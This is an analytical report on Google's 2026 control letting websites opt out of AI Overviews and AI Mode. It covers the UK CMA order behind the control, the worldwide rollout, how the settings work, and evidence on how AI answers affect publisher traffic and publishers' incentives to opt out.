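Google said it was starting with a small group in the UK to test the switch, but it gave no reason in the post for extending it worldwide. The closest it came was to say, in general terms, that it was taking account of publishers' views and talking to regulators, and it named only the CMA. It did not mention that the CMA had imposed a binding requirement that day. It presented the switch as part of a "long history of designing tools" for websites, and gave the snippet controls and Google-Extended as earlier examples.

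Google also said that sites that opt out would get no traffic or impressions from its AI search features, and that it would not use the switch as a ranking signal in the rest of Search. It did not limit either statement to a particular country. For a publisher worried about its US ranking, the promise about ranking may matter more than the order's ninth paragraph because it raises no question of jurisdiction, although Google can withdraw it.

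### How much of the worldwide release was voluntary

The UK order already required part of what Google promised. It protects publishers wherever they are, so Google had until 3 December to give website owners in every country a way to withdraw from its AI answers in the UK.

The order left Google free to decide what the switch would do outside the UK. The CMA was still making this distinction in August, when Google was already releasing parts of the control. *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), the CMA's short summary for publishers, applies the right to withdraw to Google's AI search features "in the UK".

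On this reading, extending the opt-out worldwide was a smaller step for Google than it sounds. By December, Google would have needed to offer a setting that site owners everywhere could use and publish an explanation of how it worked. It then had to choose whether the setting would take effect only in the UK or in every country. A UK-only setting would have made little sense for the Ohio newspaper, which presumably cares far more about answers in the US. This is an inference from the text of the order. Google did not give this reason in its June post, and the CMA does not make the point in its decision.

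Measured by users, the worldwide opt-out covered many times more of Google's service than the CMA had required. Google said in the post that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users. The UK has about 69 million people, so even if all of them used AI Overviews, they would make up less than 3% of the total.

### The cost of a UK-only version

Google might have gone further because a UK-only version would have cost more to build and run. The CMA's decision gives this explanation some support when it comes to training, but very little when it comes to grounding.

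The CMA found "little to no additional cost" in limiting a grounding control to UK users, because Google can already identify them. It had seen no evidence that Google would need duplicate models. In principle, Google's systems would only have to check the user's country as well as the site's setting before using a page in an answer. Google evidently already tracks the countries in which a site's pages appear in AI answers, since the figures it announced in June include them.

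Training is harder to divide by country because it happens before anyone asks a question, and one model can then write answers for users in many countries. If the Ohio newspaper withheld its articles from training and Google still wanted to use them for answers in the US, Google would need one model trained without the articles and another trained with them. The CMA accepted that limiting the training control to UK users might add some cost but expected it to be modest, partly for a reason it blacked out.

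The CMA said that Google "may choose to comply on a broader basis", which could reduce its need to run different models or systems for its UK service. This reason does not explain the June switch well, because the switch controls grounding, where the CMA had found that a UK-only version would be cheap.

Google's estimates include one example of a national version that would have cost more than a global one. In January, the CMA proposed that Google report on how accurate its AI answers are. Google's cost estimate for this included identifying which publishers were based in the UK. The CMA replied that Google could produce the report globally, and left the extra cost out of its calculations. But that cost came from sorting publishers by country, whereas the final order requires Google to sort users, which it already does.

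Limiting the control to the UK may also have created work that the CMA did not consider. Google would have had to test a setting whose effect depended on the user's country, explain it to site owners and handle their complaints when an article they had withdrawn still appeared in answers abroad. This work would probably be minor for a company of Google's size, but it could still have led Google to extend the control worldwide if it saw little to gain from keeping it national.

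### Google-Extended as a precedent

Google already had a similar worldwide control, Google-Extended. It covers training of the models behind answers shown in the UK and everywhere else, and the CMA relied on this when it concluded that the new order would not require much new technology. Google could therefore copy an existing control when it built a second one for publishers, and the reference to Google-Extended in the June post suggests that Google saw the two as related.

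The precedent of Google-Extended makes a worldwide switch less surprising, but it explains little. Google-Extended doesn't stop Search from grounding its AI answers in a site's content, so Google could offer it everywhere without putting those answers at risk, as the new switch does. Google refused to offer this kind of choice in 2024, when Google-Extended was already working worldwide, so something else must have changed by 2026.

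### Other regulators and publishers

Google also faced pressure in the EU. The European Commission had already begun investigating whether Google's use of online content for AI was anticompetitive, and the CMA said it would take account of developments there. Google's reference to "regulators", in the plural, shows that it had more than the CMA in mind.

In such cases, a worldwide control could let Google tell other authorities that publishers already had the choice those authorities were asking for, and perhaps avoid having to build a different control for each one. Google would also find it hard to defend refusing French or German publishers a control that it had given British ones and had told the CMA was feasible. These motives are plausible, but nothing that Google or the CMA has published shows that the European case influenced the decision. That case also wouldn't fully explain the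 decision, because Google could have answered the Commission by extending the control only to the EU.

Publishers outside the UK had also been pressing for a choice. Respondents to the CMA's consultation included the US trade body News Media Alliance, News Media Europe and the American review site Yelp. Google acknowledged feedback from publishers in the June post, which gives at least some support to the idea that this pressure was a reason for the worldwide extension.

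Still, publishers had complained for years without getting an opt-out from grounding. The order strengthened their case, because once the Ohio newspaper could withdraw from answers in Manchester, Google would have had to explain why the paper could not do the same in Ohio. British publishers with many readers abroad could have asked why their opt-out applied only in the UK. Publishers' pressure probably did more to extend the control beyond the UK than to bring it about.

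### How many sites Google could expect to leave

Google would have had less reason to limit the control to the UK if it expected few sites to use it. Published evidence suggests that this would have been a reasonable expectation.

The CMA cited an internal Google document showing that fewer sites blocked Google-Extended than blocked similar crawlers, such as the one OpenAI uses to collect training data. It recognised that opting out of AI answers could still harm publishers, and that the harm could grow as those answers became more central to Search. It also thought Google's index was large enough to provide substitutes for much of the content publishers withdrew. Where it was not, Google had the money to strike deals with important publishers.

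The comparison with Google-Extended is imperfect. A few publishers told the CMA that they had not used that setting partly because they were unsure what it did, so more of them might opt out with a clearer control. A few publishers also said that they expected to use the new control or rely on it in negotiations. The CMA argued for the order on the grounds that even a rarely used control would constrain Google, because publishers could use it at any time. If the CMA is right, a low number of opt-outs does not mean that the control has little effect on Google.

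The worldwide design may discourage publishers from opting out. In the June post, Google described a single switch for each site and mentioned no choice by country. A British newspaper might want to opt out of AI answers in the UK, where readers know its name and may come to it directly, but stay in them in the US, where it needs new readers to find it. With one worldwide switch, it has to give up the US traffic from AI answers to use its right in the UK, which could be a substantial loss for a publisher like the Guardian.

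A UK-only switch would have been less risky for publishers to try. A newspaper could also have opted out of AI answers in the UK, stayed in them elsewhere, and compared its traffic in the two places, which would have given it some of the evidence that publishers have struggled to get. A worldwide switch makes that comparison much harder.

None of this shows that Google chose the worldwide version to discourage opt-outs. Google may have chosen it because it is simpler, and most publishers that want to leave AI answers probably want to leave them everywhere. The CMA had also said in advance that Google could comply more broadly than the order required. But the effect on publishers is the same whatever the motive, and it makes the worldwide extension look less like a pure concession.

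### Whether Google would have built the control without the order

Documents from the US monopoly case show that Google had considered such a control long before the CMA proposed one. The CMA dated this work to April 2024 at the latest. Google announced its switch on the day the final order appeared, so it must have started building it earlier.

But evaluating a control doesn't mean launching it, and Google had decided against this one in 2024. Before the January draft, it was still telling the CMA that the control would involve "massive complexity". Its public position then changed as the CMA's process advanced, and it made each announcement on a day when the CMA published something. It also began testing in the UK, the only country where an order was coming, though it could have started anywhere if it had been acting mainly on feedback from publishers around the world.

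The CMA assumed in its cost and benefit calculations that Google would keep its existing controls if there were no order. This is only limited evidence that Google would have built no new control on its own, because the CMA needed a baseline for comparison and redacted part of its reasoning for choosing this one. The CMA also argued that a voluntary control would not solve the problem, because publishers would have no assurance that Google was honouring it. That is a good reason to have an order even if Google would have built a control without one, but it doesn't show what Google would have done.

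Google probably would not have launched this control in mid-2026 without pressure from the CMA. That pressure began when the CMA designated Google in October 2025 and continued through the final order. Google might have introduced something similar later, particularly if the European Commission had demanded it.

Google's reasons for making the control work worldwide are much less clear. The best explanation on the published evidence is that the order already obliged Google to serve site owners in every country, and that Google saw little advantage in limiting the effect of their choice to the UK. The prospect of similar demands elsewhere was probably a further reason. Google's internal documents could confirm or refute this, as they did for its refusal in 2024. The CMA has seen some of the more recent ones, but it redacted most of what it wrote about them.

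## How the control spread from UK sites to all sites, June to December 2026

Google took just under three months to extend its control from a test group in the UK to every website. It finished on 31 August, three months before the UK order took effect. Google did not release the click figures that publishers need to judge the control until 1 December, two days before the deadline.

### From a test group to every site

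Only sites with .co.uk addresses had the control at first, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Generative AI Controls Rolling Out Beyond UK Sites* (2026). Some large UK publishers, such as The Guardian, use .com addresses, so they may have had to wait along with everyone else.

The first users had little guidance. Google's detailed help page apparently did not exist on launch day but had appeared by 25 June, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026).

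By 9 July, site owners in the US and other countries were posting on LinkedIn that they had the control too. One user found it on a few sites but not on others, and Search Engine Roundtable's editor saw it appear overnight on his own site but not on others he could access. These posts are good evidence that the wider release had begun by early July, but they don't show how many sites it had reached.

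Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reports that Google then updated its help page to say that, as of 31 August, it had "rolled out this control to all websites worldwide". Google released the companion performance report to everyone at the same time, although sites with very little data may not see one.

In October, Google added the control to its general guidance on how site owners can limit what they share with Search, according to *Google Updates Control What You Share With Google Search Doc* (Schwartz, 2026).

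### What the control does

The control is in the Search Console settings, so an owner who hasn't registered a site there must do so first. The older robots.txt rules and snippet tags don't require an account.

Search Console divides websites into what Google calls properties. A domain property covers everything under a domain name, including subdomains such as a separate address for a blog. A URL-prefix property covers only the addresses that begin in the same way, such as all the pages in one directory. Google offers up to three settings for each property:

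- **Include** lets Google link to the property's pages in AI search features and ground answers on them.
- **Exclude** stops both, and the property gets no impressions or visits from those features.
- **Inherit** makes the property follow the setting of a property above it.

The control is set to "include" by default for a whole domain and to "inherit" for any property below it, so a site stays in the AI answers if its owner does nothing.

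Google says content drops out of AI answers within one or two days of a change to the control, although copies stored in its systems can keep some of it there for longer. Using the control should usually be faster than changing the snippet tags.

According to PPC Land, the control covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles. Google expects to update this list as Search develops. It had accepted the CMA's idea of defining the scope by function but objected to a proposal to list every product as well. In July, its help page nevertheless used a list.

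### What the control leaves alone

Excluding a site does not affect training or the Gemini app. Google-Extended covers both, so a publisher that wants to keep its content out of all of Google's AI answers and models has to use two controls.

Google still indexes and ranks an excluded site's pages, and it may also use them to help its systems interpret the language of queries and web pages.

AI answers can still cover the subject of an excluded page by drawing on other sites, and Google warns site owners that content from those sites may look similar to theirs.

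The control also does not override an owner's choice to take part in other Google services, such as Merchant Center, through which shops send Google their product details. If a shop excludes its website but keeps sending those details, its products could presumably still appear in AI answers, because Google did not get the information by crawling the site.

### Excluding a site but including one directory

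The inherit setting lets an owner treat parts of a site differently. Suppose the Ohio newspaper wants to keep its journalism out of AI answers but thinks its recipes benefit from the exposure. It sets its domain property to exclude, and every property below it inherits that setting. It then registers the recipes directory as a URL-prefix property and sets that property to include.

| Property | Setting | Result in AI search features |
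|---|---|---|
| Whole domain | Exclude | Pages stay out unless a property below has its own setting |
| /recipes/ | Include | Recipes can appear |
| /recipes/baking/ | Inherit | Baking recipes can appear, because /recipes/ is the closest property with its own setting |
| /sport/ | Inherit | Sports pages stay out, because the domain's setting applies |

If the newspaper later changes the setting for the whole domain, the recipes property will keep its own setting until the paper switches it back to "inherit."

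The rule about the closest property can also leave pages included that a publisher meant to exclude. Suppose a former employee registered the newspaper's main web address as a URL-prefix property and set it to include. Most of the pages would follow that setting instead of the domain's exclusion, because that property is closer to them. Google also treats versions of an address with and without "www", or with "http" instead of "https", as separate, so a setting on one does not apply to the other.

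Site owners can set the control for a single directory, although PPC Land describes it as working only for a whole domain. Google's own examples include directories whose owners override the setting above them. The newspaper could also do the reverse of the example and include its whole site except for one directory. Google therefore seems to have met the order's requirement for directory-level control well before the deadline.

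An owner might be able to control a single page by registering its address as a separate property, but a newspaper could hardly do this for thousands of articles. After its consultation, the CMA added wording to the order that requires directory-level and page-level controls to work "effectively and efficiently", because it thought a control that was hard to use was unlikely to deliver the expected benefits.

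Google and the publishers disagree about how the control should work for individual pages. Several respondents told the CMA that its benefits depended on things like whether publishers could automate it, whether it worked with other systems and how fast it took effect. Google replied that requiring these qualities would be disproportionate and would not make the control more effective. For a newspaper, automation is probably the most important of them, because its publishing software could add a tag to each article far more easily than an employee could change settings in Search Console.

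### No choice by country

None of the settings lets a site owner opt out in only one country. Google's help page listed no such option in July, and Search Engine Roundtable described the same kind of site-wide switch when Google released the control worldwide. The Ohio newspaper therefore cannot opt out of AI answers in the UK and stay in them in the US.

A publisher with national editions can partly limit its opt-out to UK users by giving each edition its own setting. For example, it might exclude a British edition on a .co.uk address and include an American one on a .com address. But the order distinguishes users by location, and these settings apply to each edition wherever the user is. Google would stop using the British edition in answers shown to Americans, and could still use the American edition in answers shown to people in Manchester.

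The lack of a UK-only setting probably does not breach the order. The order requires a control that keeps content out of answers shown in the UK, which a worldwide exclusion does, and the CMA had already said that Google could comply on a broader basis. A publisher could still argue, with some force commercially, that a control is not "effective" if using it in the UK means giving up traffic everywhere else.

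### The performance report and its missing clicks

Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced the companion report on 3 June. The report counts a site's impressions in Google's AI features. Owners can break the figures down by page, country and date, in intervals as short as an hour. For Search, they can also see which types of device people used. These impressions still count towards the site's overall Search figures.

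The Ohio newspaper can see from the country figures how often its pages appeared in AI answers in the UK, but it cannot opt out of AI answers in the UK alone.

As of 1 September, the report had no data on clicks or search queries. Impressions are a poor basis for deciding whether to opt out, because a newspaper whose pages appeared in AI answers 100,000 times in a month might have got 5,000 visits from them or 50. Three days after the launch, Southern (2026) pointed out in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* that publishers lacked the click data they needed. Google had said only that it was working with site owners to find out what would help them and might add more metrics over time.

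A month before the UK deadline, Google still gave no date for reporting clicks from its AI answers and said it had nothing to announce about further AI data (Southern, 2026, *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline*). On 1 December, it added clicks and click-through rates to Search Console (Southern, 2026, *Google Search Console Now Shows Clicks From AI Overviews & AI Mode*). So for three months, every site owner in the world could leave Google's AI answers, but none could see in Search Console how many visits they would lose by doing so.

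The timing suggests that the order determined when Google released the click data, if not whether it would.

The new click figures also seem to be available outside the UK. Sanchez (2026), in *Search Console AI Clicks*, found them for sites belonging to a US marketing agency's clients. This is only one agency, but it would be odd for Google to restrict the figures to UK sites after releasing the rest of the report worldwide.

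Wilson-Beales (2026) describes two reports in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*. One covers AI features in Discover, and the other combines AI Overviews and AI Mode, which the order allows.

Google may also be going beyond the order in the data it gives site owners. *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Google is adding query groups, which combine similar searches, and an "AI impression share". Publishers had asked the CMA for information about which searches lead to AI answers showing their content, but the CMA did not require Google to provide it. On the same day as Schwartz's report, Southern described both features as still to come, so some owners may have received them before others.

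Early readings of the click data conflict. Google says that half of the sites with daily impressions in its AI search features get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales did not find this on most of the sites he checked. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) describes a ten-site check in which the AI rate was less than half the rate for web search. Sanchez found a higher rate in the AI features on most of his agency's client sites. These samples are too small to refute Google's claim, which allows for half of all such sites doing no better in AI answers. The figures also cannot measure how many people would have visited a site if Google had not shown them an AI answer.

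### A shared signal for training

On 30 October, before the deadline, Google also said it planned to support a robots.txt signal that would let a site refuse AI training by several companies at once (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*). Microsoft's Bing announced the same plan. The proposal is before the Internet Engineering Task Force, and Google aims to support it in 2027.

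If a site uses the signal and does not mention Google-Extended, Google plans to treat the site as if it had blocked Google-Extended. Google-Extended also controls grounding in the Gemini app, so a newspaper that objected only to training would lose its links in Gemini's answers too. It could avoid this by explicitly allowing Google-Extended, but it would presumably be allowing Google to train on its articles again.

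The new signal applies to training and would not keep a page out of AI Overviews or AI Mode, so it gives the CMA little reason to reconsider directory-level and page-level control.

### The control and the order on 3 December

The table compares the order's main duties with what Google was offering when most of them took effect.

| Duty under the order | In place by 3 December 2026 | Still due or unconfirmed | Also offered outside the UK? |
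|---|---|---|---|
| Directory-level control over grounding in Search | Yes, through URL-prefix properties | Whether the CMA considers it efficient enough | Yes |
| Page-level control over grounding in Search | No dedicated control | Due 3 March 2027 | Google has yet to offer it anywhere |
| Control over grounding outside Search | Google-Extended | Whether Google has made its scope clear enough | Yes |
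| Control over training, including fine-tuning | Google-Extended | Whether it covers models that do more than write AI answers | Yes |
| Impressions | Yes, since June for the first sites | Nothing apparent | Yes |
| Clicks and click-through rate | Yes, since 1 December | Nothing apparent | Apparently yes |
| A way to identify visits from AI search features | Unconfirmed | Due 3 December | Unconfirmed |
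| Explanations of the controls and of how Google uses content | Help pages | A definition of scope by function; whether the detail is sufficient | Yes, the help pages are public |
| Clear and accurate attribution | Links in AI answers | Whether Google has improved them and explained how it checks them | Links yes; the duty itself no |
| No penalty for opting out | Google's promise about ranking | Outside verification | Yes, the promise names no country |

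The controls were largely ready by the deadline, except for the one for single pages. Most of the duties still unconfirmed concern information, and outsiders will find some of them hard to check.

One example is the duty to let publishers identify visits from AI answers. Search Console now gives the Ohio newspaper a total for clicks but does not show which visits those were. The CMA expects Google to supply referral information, which marks where a visit came from, so that the newspaper can combine it with its own analytics. The CMA preferred this to making Google calculate a measure of quality, because publishers would trust their own figures more.

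The attribution duty is also hard to assess from outside. Google's AI answers already included links before the order, so links in December are not evidence that the order changed anything. The CMA expects Google to explain how it selects the sources it credits and how publishers can report a wrong or missing link. It does not require Google to create a separate complaints process for this, because it thought that would be too onerous given the billions of websites in Google's index.

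Google could still limit the page-level control to the UK, since its June promise of a worldwide release applied to the switch it was then testing. But it has made every other part of the control available worldwide, so it would probably find a UK-only version for single pages awkward to explain. The published evidence also gives no reason to think that a UK-only version would be much cheaper.

### Google's first compliance report

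The CMA does not appear to have said publicly whether Google met the December deadline. It may not receive Google's own account until 3 January 2027, when the first compliance report is due. That report must cover the six months of preparation and Google's compliance on the first day the duties applied.

In its report to the CMA, Google must explain the technical basis of each control and what it has done to tell publishers about it. It must also supply every version of the explanations it has published and state how far it has followed the CMA's reading of the order. A "nominated officer", whom Google appoints to monitor its compliance, must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to make sure the report is complete and accurate.

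Publishers will have to wait longer to read any of this, because the CMA has set no date for the public version. In the meantime, it has invited them to comment on Google's changes, directly or through their trade associations.

Google's switch cannot be set for a single country, so the report's opt-out data will not show how many site owners wanted to leave AI answers in the UK and how many were thinking of readers elsewhere.

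## What publishers outside the UK gained and whether they use it

Since 31 August, a newspaper in Ohio or Mumbai has been able to keep its articles out of Google's AI answers worldwide and stay in the ordinary results. Few publishers seem to have done so. AI answers reduce visits to websites, but a site that opts out alone regains few of those visits, because Google can usually write the same answer from other sites.

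### What the rest of the world lacks

Outside the UK, publishers have the control only because Google chooses to offer it. Search Engine Journal calls the UK order "a legal obligation" and Google's switch "a voluntary product change". If the Mumbai newspaper opts out and an AI Overview in Manchester still uses its articles, the newspaper can complain to the CMA. It can't complain to the CMA about an AI Overview in Mumbai, so it would have to find another authority or bring its own legal claim.

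Google could also withdraw the control in India at any time, which the order prevents it from doing in the UK, or stop showing Indian sites their clicks from AI answers. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that in November Google still had not confirmed that publishers outside the UK would get click figures. Those publishers now appear to have the figures, but the order does not require Google to keep supplying them for answers shown outside the UK, or to attribute content clearly in those answers.

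These gaps matter less while Google runs the same system everywhere. If the CMA made Google fix a fault in the control, the Mumbai newspaper would probably benefit too. But the CMA might never learn of a fault that affected only answers in Hindi.

### How AI answers change clicks

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports the best evidence, a randomised experiment on 1,065 US desktop users of Google. Each installed a browser extension for two weeks in January or February 2026. For one group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. A control group saw Google as usual, and a third group got AI Mode for every search.

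When a search triggered an AI Overview, people who saw it made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites, compared with 0.61 for people whose browser extension hid it, so the Overview cut clicks by about 38%. With the Overview, 72% of searches led to no outside click, compared with 54% without it. The two groups behaved much the same on searches that triggered no Overview, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. They also searched about equally often, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. Agarwal and Sen later put the fall at 39.8%.

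Almost all of the effect came from Overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, getting 0.12 per search when the Overview above it was shown, compared with 0.23 when the Overview was hidden. Hiding the Overviews made no measurable difference to how satisfied people were with Google.

The participants were paid volunteers who browsed actively, and the browser extension did not cover phones. This limits how well the findings apply to the Mumbai newspaper, since many of its readers presumably search on phones.

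*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports a similar pattern in the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Participants clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the Overview on about 1% of visits, and they ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an Overview, compared with 16% of pages without one.

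The differences held after the researchers allowed for query type and each person's habits. But the Pew data are observational, so they can't show that the Overviews caused the differences. The researchers collected the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. Pew's percentages look much lower than the experiment's partly because Pew counted only the next page a person visited, while the experiment counted every outside click from a search.

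A third study, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan's *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), found a smaller effect. It compared search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French. Google launched AI Overviews in the US in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until after the study period. Visits to the English articles fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

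That 5% average includes many people who never saw an AI Overview, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the US and Google showed Overviews on only some searches. If US readers accounted for the whole fall, their search visits would have dropped by about 12% to 14%. The study's design also can't rule out other changes in 2024 that affected readers of English more than readers of German or French.

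Some sites may even benefit from AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found Reddit communities had more comments after exposure to AI Overviews, which often link to Reddit.

Publishers' own figures on search traffic vary widely. A survey by the US trade body Digital Content Next found that visits from Google Search fell by a median of 10% year on year over eight weeks in mid-2025 (*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, 2026). DMG Media told the CMA that its click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*, 2026). That figure is probably a worst case, since DMG Media wanted the CMA to act.

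### Google's objections to the figures

In August 2025, Google said that the total number of clicks it sends to websites was "relatively stable". It said third-party reports of dramatic losses in traffic were often based on "flawed methodologies, isolated examples", or declines that began before AI answers arrived. Pixel Envy's *Google Says A.I. Search Is Just Great* points out that Google gave no numbers, and that if people were searching more while total clicks stayed flat, clicks per search must have fallen.

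In July 2026, Google executive Nick Fox said that AI features in Search send billions of clicks to websites every week. Southern (2026) notes in *Google Puts A Number On AI Search Clicks, Without The Data* that outsiders can't check this. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't show how many clicks the same searches would have produced without the AI answers.

Google's objection to the trade body's survey is fair, because a publisher's traffic can fall for many reasons. The objection is much weaker against Agarwal and Sen's field experiment, which randomly assigned who saw the Overviews. Google's own randomised experiment, which the CMA cited, also found that Overviews reduced clicks. Agarwal and Sen also tested Google's claim about "higher quality" clicks, and found that readers in both groups stayed on the sites they visited for about as long and were about as likely to leave at once.

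The effect may be changing, though. The click-through rate on ordinary results beside an AI Overview rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026, according to figures from the marketing agency Seer Interactive reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Click Through Rates Improving For Organic Results With AI Overviews* (2026). That was still below the 3.2% of January 2025, and Search Engine Roundtable noticed that some of Seer's older figures did not match its new ones.

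### What one site loses by leaving

Most of these studies compare search results pages with an AI answer to pages without one. When a publisher opts out, the answer usually stays on the page and only the publisher's link disappears, so those studies don't directly measure the effect of opting out.

The numbers below are illustrative. The totals come from the field experiment, but the newspaper's share of them is an assumption. For every 1,000 searches that show an AI Overview, people make about 380 clicks to outside sites. Agarwal and Sen found that about 8% of clicks came from links inside the Overviews, which would be about 30 of the 380. The other 350 are on ordinary results. Without an Overview, the same searches would lead to about 610 clicks, all on ordinary results.

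Suppose the Ohio newspaper is one of three sites linked in the Overview and gets a third of the clicks there, as well as a tenth of the clicks on ordinary results. It then gets 10 visits from the Overview and 35 from its ordinary listing, or 45 in all. If it opts out and Google fills the Overview from other sites, it keeps the 35 and loses at most 10, since some of those ten readers may find its ordinary listing instead. It would get 61 visits if the Overview disappeared, but one newspaper opting out will rarely cause that.

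Leaving could cost the newspaper little. At $20 in advertising per 1,000 visits, it would lose about $2,000 a month for every 10 million searches of this kind. Leaving would pay only if ordinary clicks made up for that loss, or if the refusal led Google to offer more than that for the content.

The loss could also be larger than in this example. In Seer's data, pages cited in an AI Overview get about 120% more clicks per impression than uncited pages shown alongside one, according to WrittenlyHub's *The 61% AI Overview CTR Drop Isn't What It Looks Like*. If the citation caused all of that difference, a site that opted out would lose more than half of its visits from searches where it had been cited. The citation probably causes only part of the difference, since Google tends to cite pages that already suit the search.

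Since 1 December, publishers have been able to replace some of these assumptions with their own figures. Wilson-Beales suggests adding up a site's AI clicks from Search and Discover to see how much traffic opting out would put at risk. The total overstates the loss if some of those readers would still come through ordinary results.

### Why publishers would have to leave together

If many sites opted out, Google might show fewer AI Overviews. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Google says it shows them only where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses", and it would presumably have less confidence with weaker sources. The table continues the example with the newspaper's visits per 1,000 searches.

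| AI Overviews that disappear because other sites leave | Newspaper stays in | Newspaper leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 35 |
| Half | 53 | 48 |
| All | 61 | 61 |

If *q* is the share of Overviews that disappear, the newspaper gets 45 + 16*q* visits by staying in and 35 + 26*q* by leaving. If it leaves along with many others, it gets more visits than it does today once *q* passes about 38%. But at any given *q* below 100%, it would get even more by staying in while the others left. Every publisher has the same incentive, so they may never start to leave, even if leaving together would help them all.

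The incentive to stay in the Overviews is probably stronger than the table shows, because each site that remains would compete with fewer others for the links. If the Ohio newspaper became the only linked site and took all 30 clicks, it would get 65 visits, more than it would get if Google showed no Overviews.

A publisher whose content Google can't replace could gain by opting out, whatever other publishers do. If the newspaper is the only source for its county's court records, opting out alone might remove the Overview from most searches about them. A recipe site has almost no such advantage, and even the newspaper could lose it if another site reported the same facts and supplied the answer.

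Publishers that opted out together would have more effect now that the control applies worldwide. If it had applied only in the UK, Google's AI answers would have stayed the same for more than 97% of their users even if every newspaper in the world had opted out. Now a joint opt-out would affect answers in the US and India too. The publishers would also lose more, because they can't opt out in some countries and not others.

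English-language publishers would find it hard to organise a joint withdrawal from Google's AI answers, because Google has so many other sources in English. It may be easier in a smaller language such as Danish, where a few publishers produce much of the original news. Before the worldwide release, Danish publishers could have opted out only of AI answers shown in the UK, which few of their readers see. But competing publishers that agreed to withdraw together might face trouble under competition law.

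### How the May 2026 redesign raised the stakes

Google's May 2026 redesign of Search brought AI Overviews and AI Mode closer together. Over the preceding year, Google had also spread AI Mode across its search pages, according to *Google AI search reshapes traffic as publishers weigh blocking crawlers* (Chang, 2026). *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results* (The Decoder) reports that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by June.

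A newspaper loses more per search by leaving AI Mode than by leaving AI Overviews, because AI Mode has no ordinary list of results in which the newspaper would still appear. In the field experiment, people in the AI Mode group made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.52 across all searches in the control group. Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or found ways to avoid AI Mode.

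As a rough illustration, suppose the newspaper gets a tenth of the 360 clicks from 1,000 AI Mode searches. It would lose all 36 by leaving. If a fifth of the searches in the earlier example moved to AI Mode, the newspaper would get about 43 visits by staying and 28 by leaving on its own. It would then lose 35% of its visits by leaving, up from 22%. Publishers leaving together would also achieve less, because Google builds AI Mode around an answer and is less likely to bring back the ordinary list.

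Because one switch covers both features, a publisher gives up more by using it as Google moves more searches into AI Mode.

*AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google has started to put Top Stories, its row of news headlines, inside some AI Overviews, and that news sites that opt out may lose their place there. Google has not confirmed this. Wilson-Beales adds that Google doesn't say in its help pages whether its AI click figures include those headlines, so publishers can't tell how much of their AI traffic comes from them.

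Google has also made links in AI answers more prominent and added carousels of recent articles. David Buttle, the founder of SPUR, a publisher coalition that works on AI standards, thinks Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic to keep them from opting out, without paying them. That is plausible, though many publishers had asked for more prominent links.

### Who has opted out

No major publisher appears to have announced that it has opted out of Google's AI answers. Most that have spoken publicly were waiting for data.

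In June, Phil Andraos of Reuters Digital said there was "not enough data" to decide and that Reuters would probably run tests, according to Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a US company that sells advertising for independent websites, called the option "nonsensical" and doubted anyone would use it. Thomas Lue Lytzen of the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet expected many publishers to stay in because "they fear the unknown".

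*'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that speakers at a London conference on 30 June urged publishers to experiment and said it would be a "travesty" if none did. Josh Muncke of The Economist Group was on the panel, but by November his team had not tested the control, Abu-Fadel reports. Carly Steven of the Daily Mail said it still mattered to be "on the surfaces where users are". Chris Dicker, whose company Candr Media owns the review site Trusted Reviews, said that "everyone is holding off".

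These few companies are mostly British and American, and most spoke before they had click figures. Google released the figures on 1 December, just after Black Friday, when sites that earn money from shopping are reluctant to risk their traffic. Any wave of tests would probably come in early 2027.

Some publishers have gone further with the older controls. An unnamed executive who attended a private Google briefing for about 80 large publishers in May told Digiday that some were already blocking Google-Extended and others were working out what would happen if they left Google's index altogether. The executive gave no numbers, but the account suggests that publishers' caution about the new switch does not come from satisfaction with Google.

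Outsiders may never be able to count the opt-outs properly, because the new setting is stored in a private Search Console account and isn't visible on the site. Robots.txt files are public, so researchers can count how many sites block Google-Extended or OpenAI's crawler. Nosnippet tags are also public.

A researcher could search repeatedly for topics on which Google used to cite a site and check whether its links had vanished. That might work for a large newspaper that Google cites every day, but it would be weak evidence about a small site, which may be missing from an answer simply because Google chose other sources. Third-party software can't help because, as Wilson-Beales notes, Google does not yet provide AI clicks and impressions through the connection such tools use to collect Search Console data.

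Google knows the total take-up and must give the CMA data on it in its compliance reports. The order does not require Google to publish figures for India or the US.

### Licensing deals

Google has been running licensing pilots with some news companies, so a publisher that stays in may hope to be paid. But according to Tobitt, the New York Post reported in June that Google had threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. If so, a publisher in talks with Google would risk losing a licence fee as well as some clicks by opting out.

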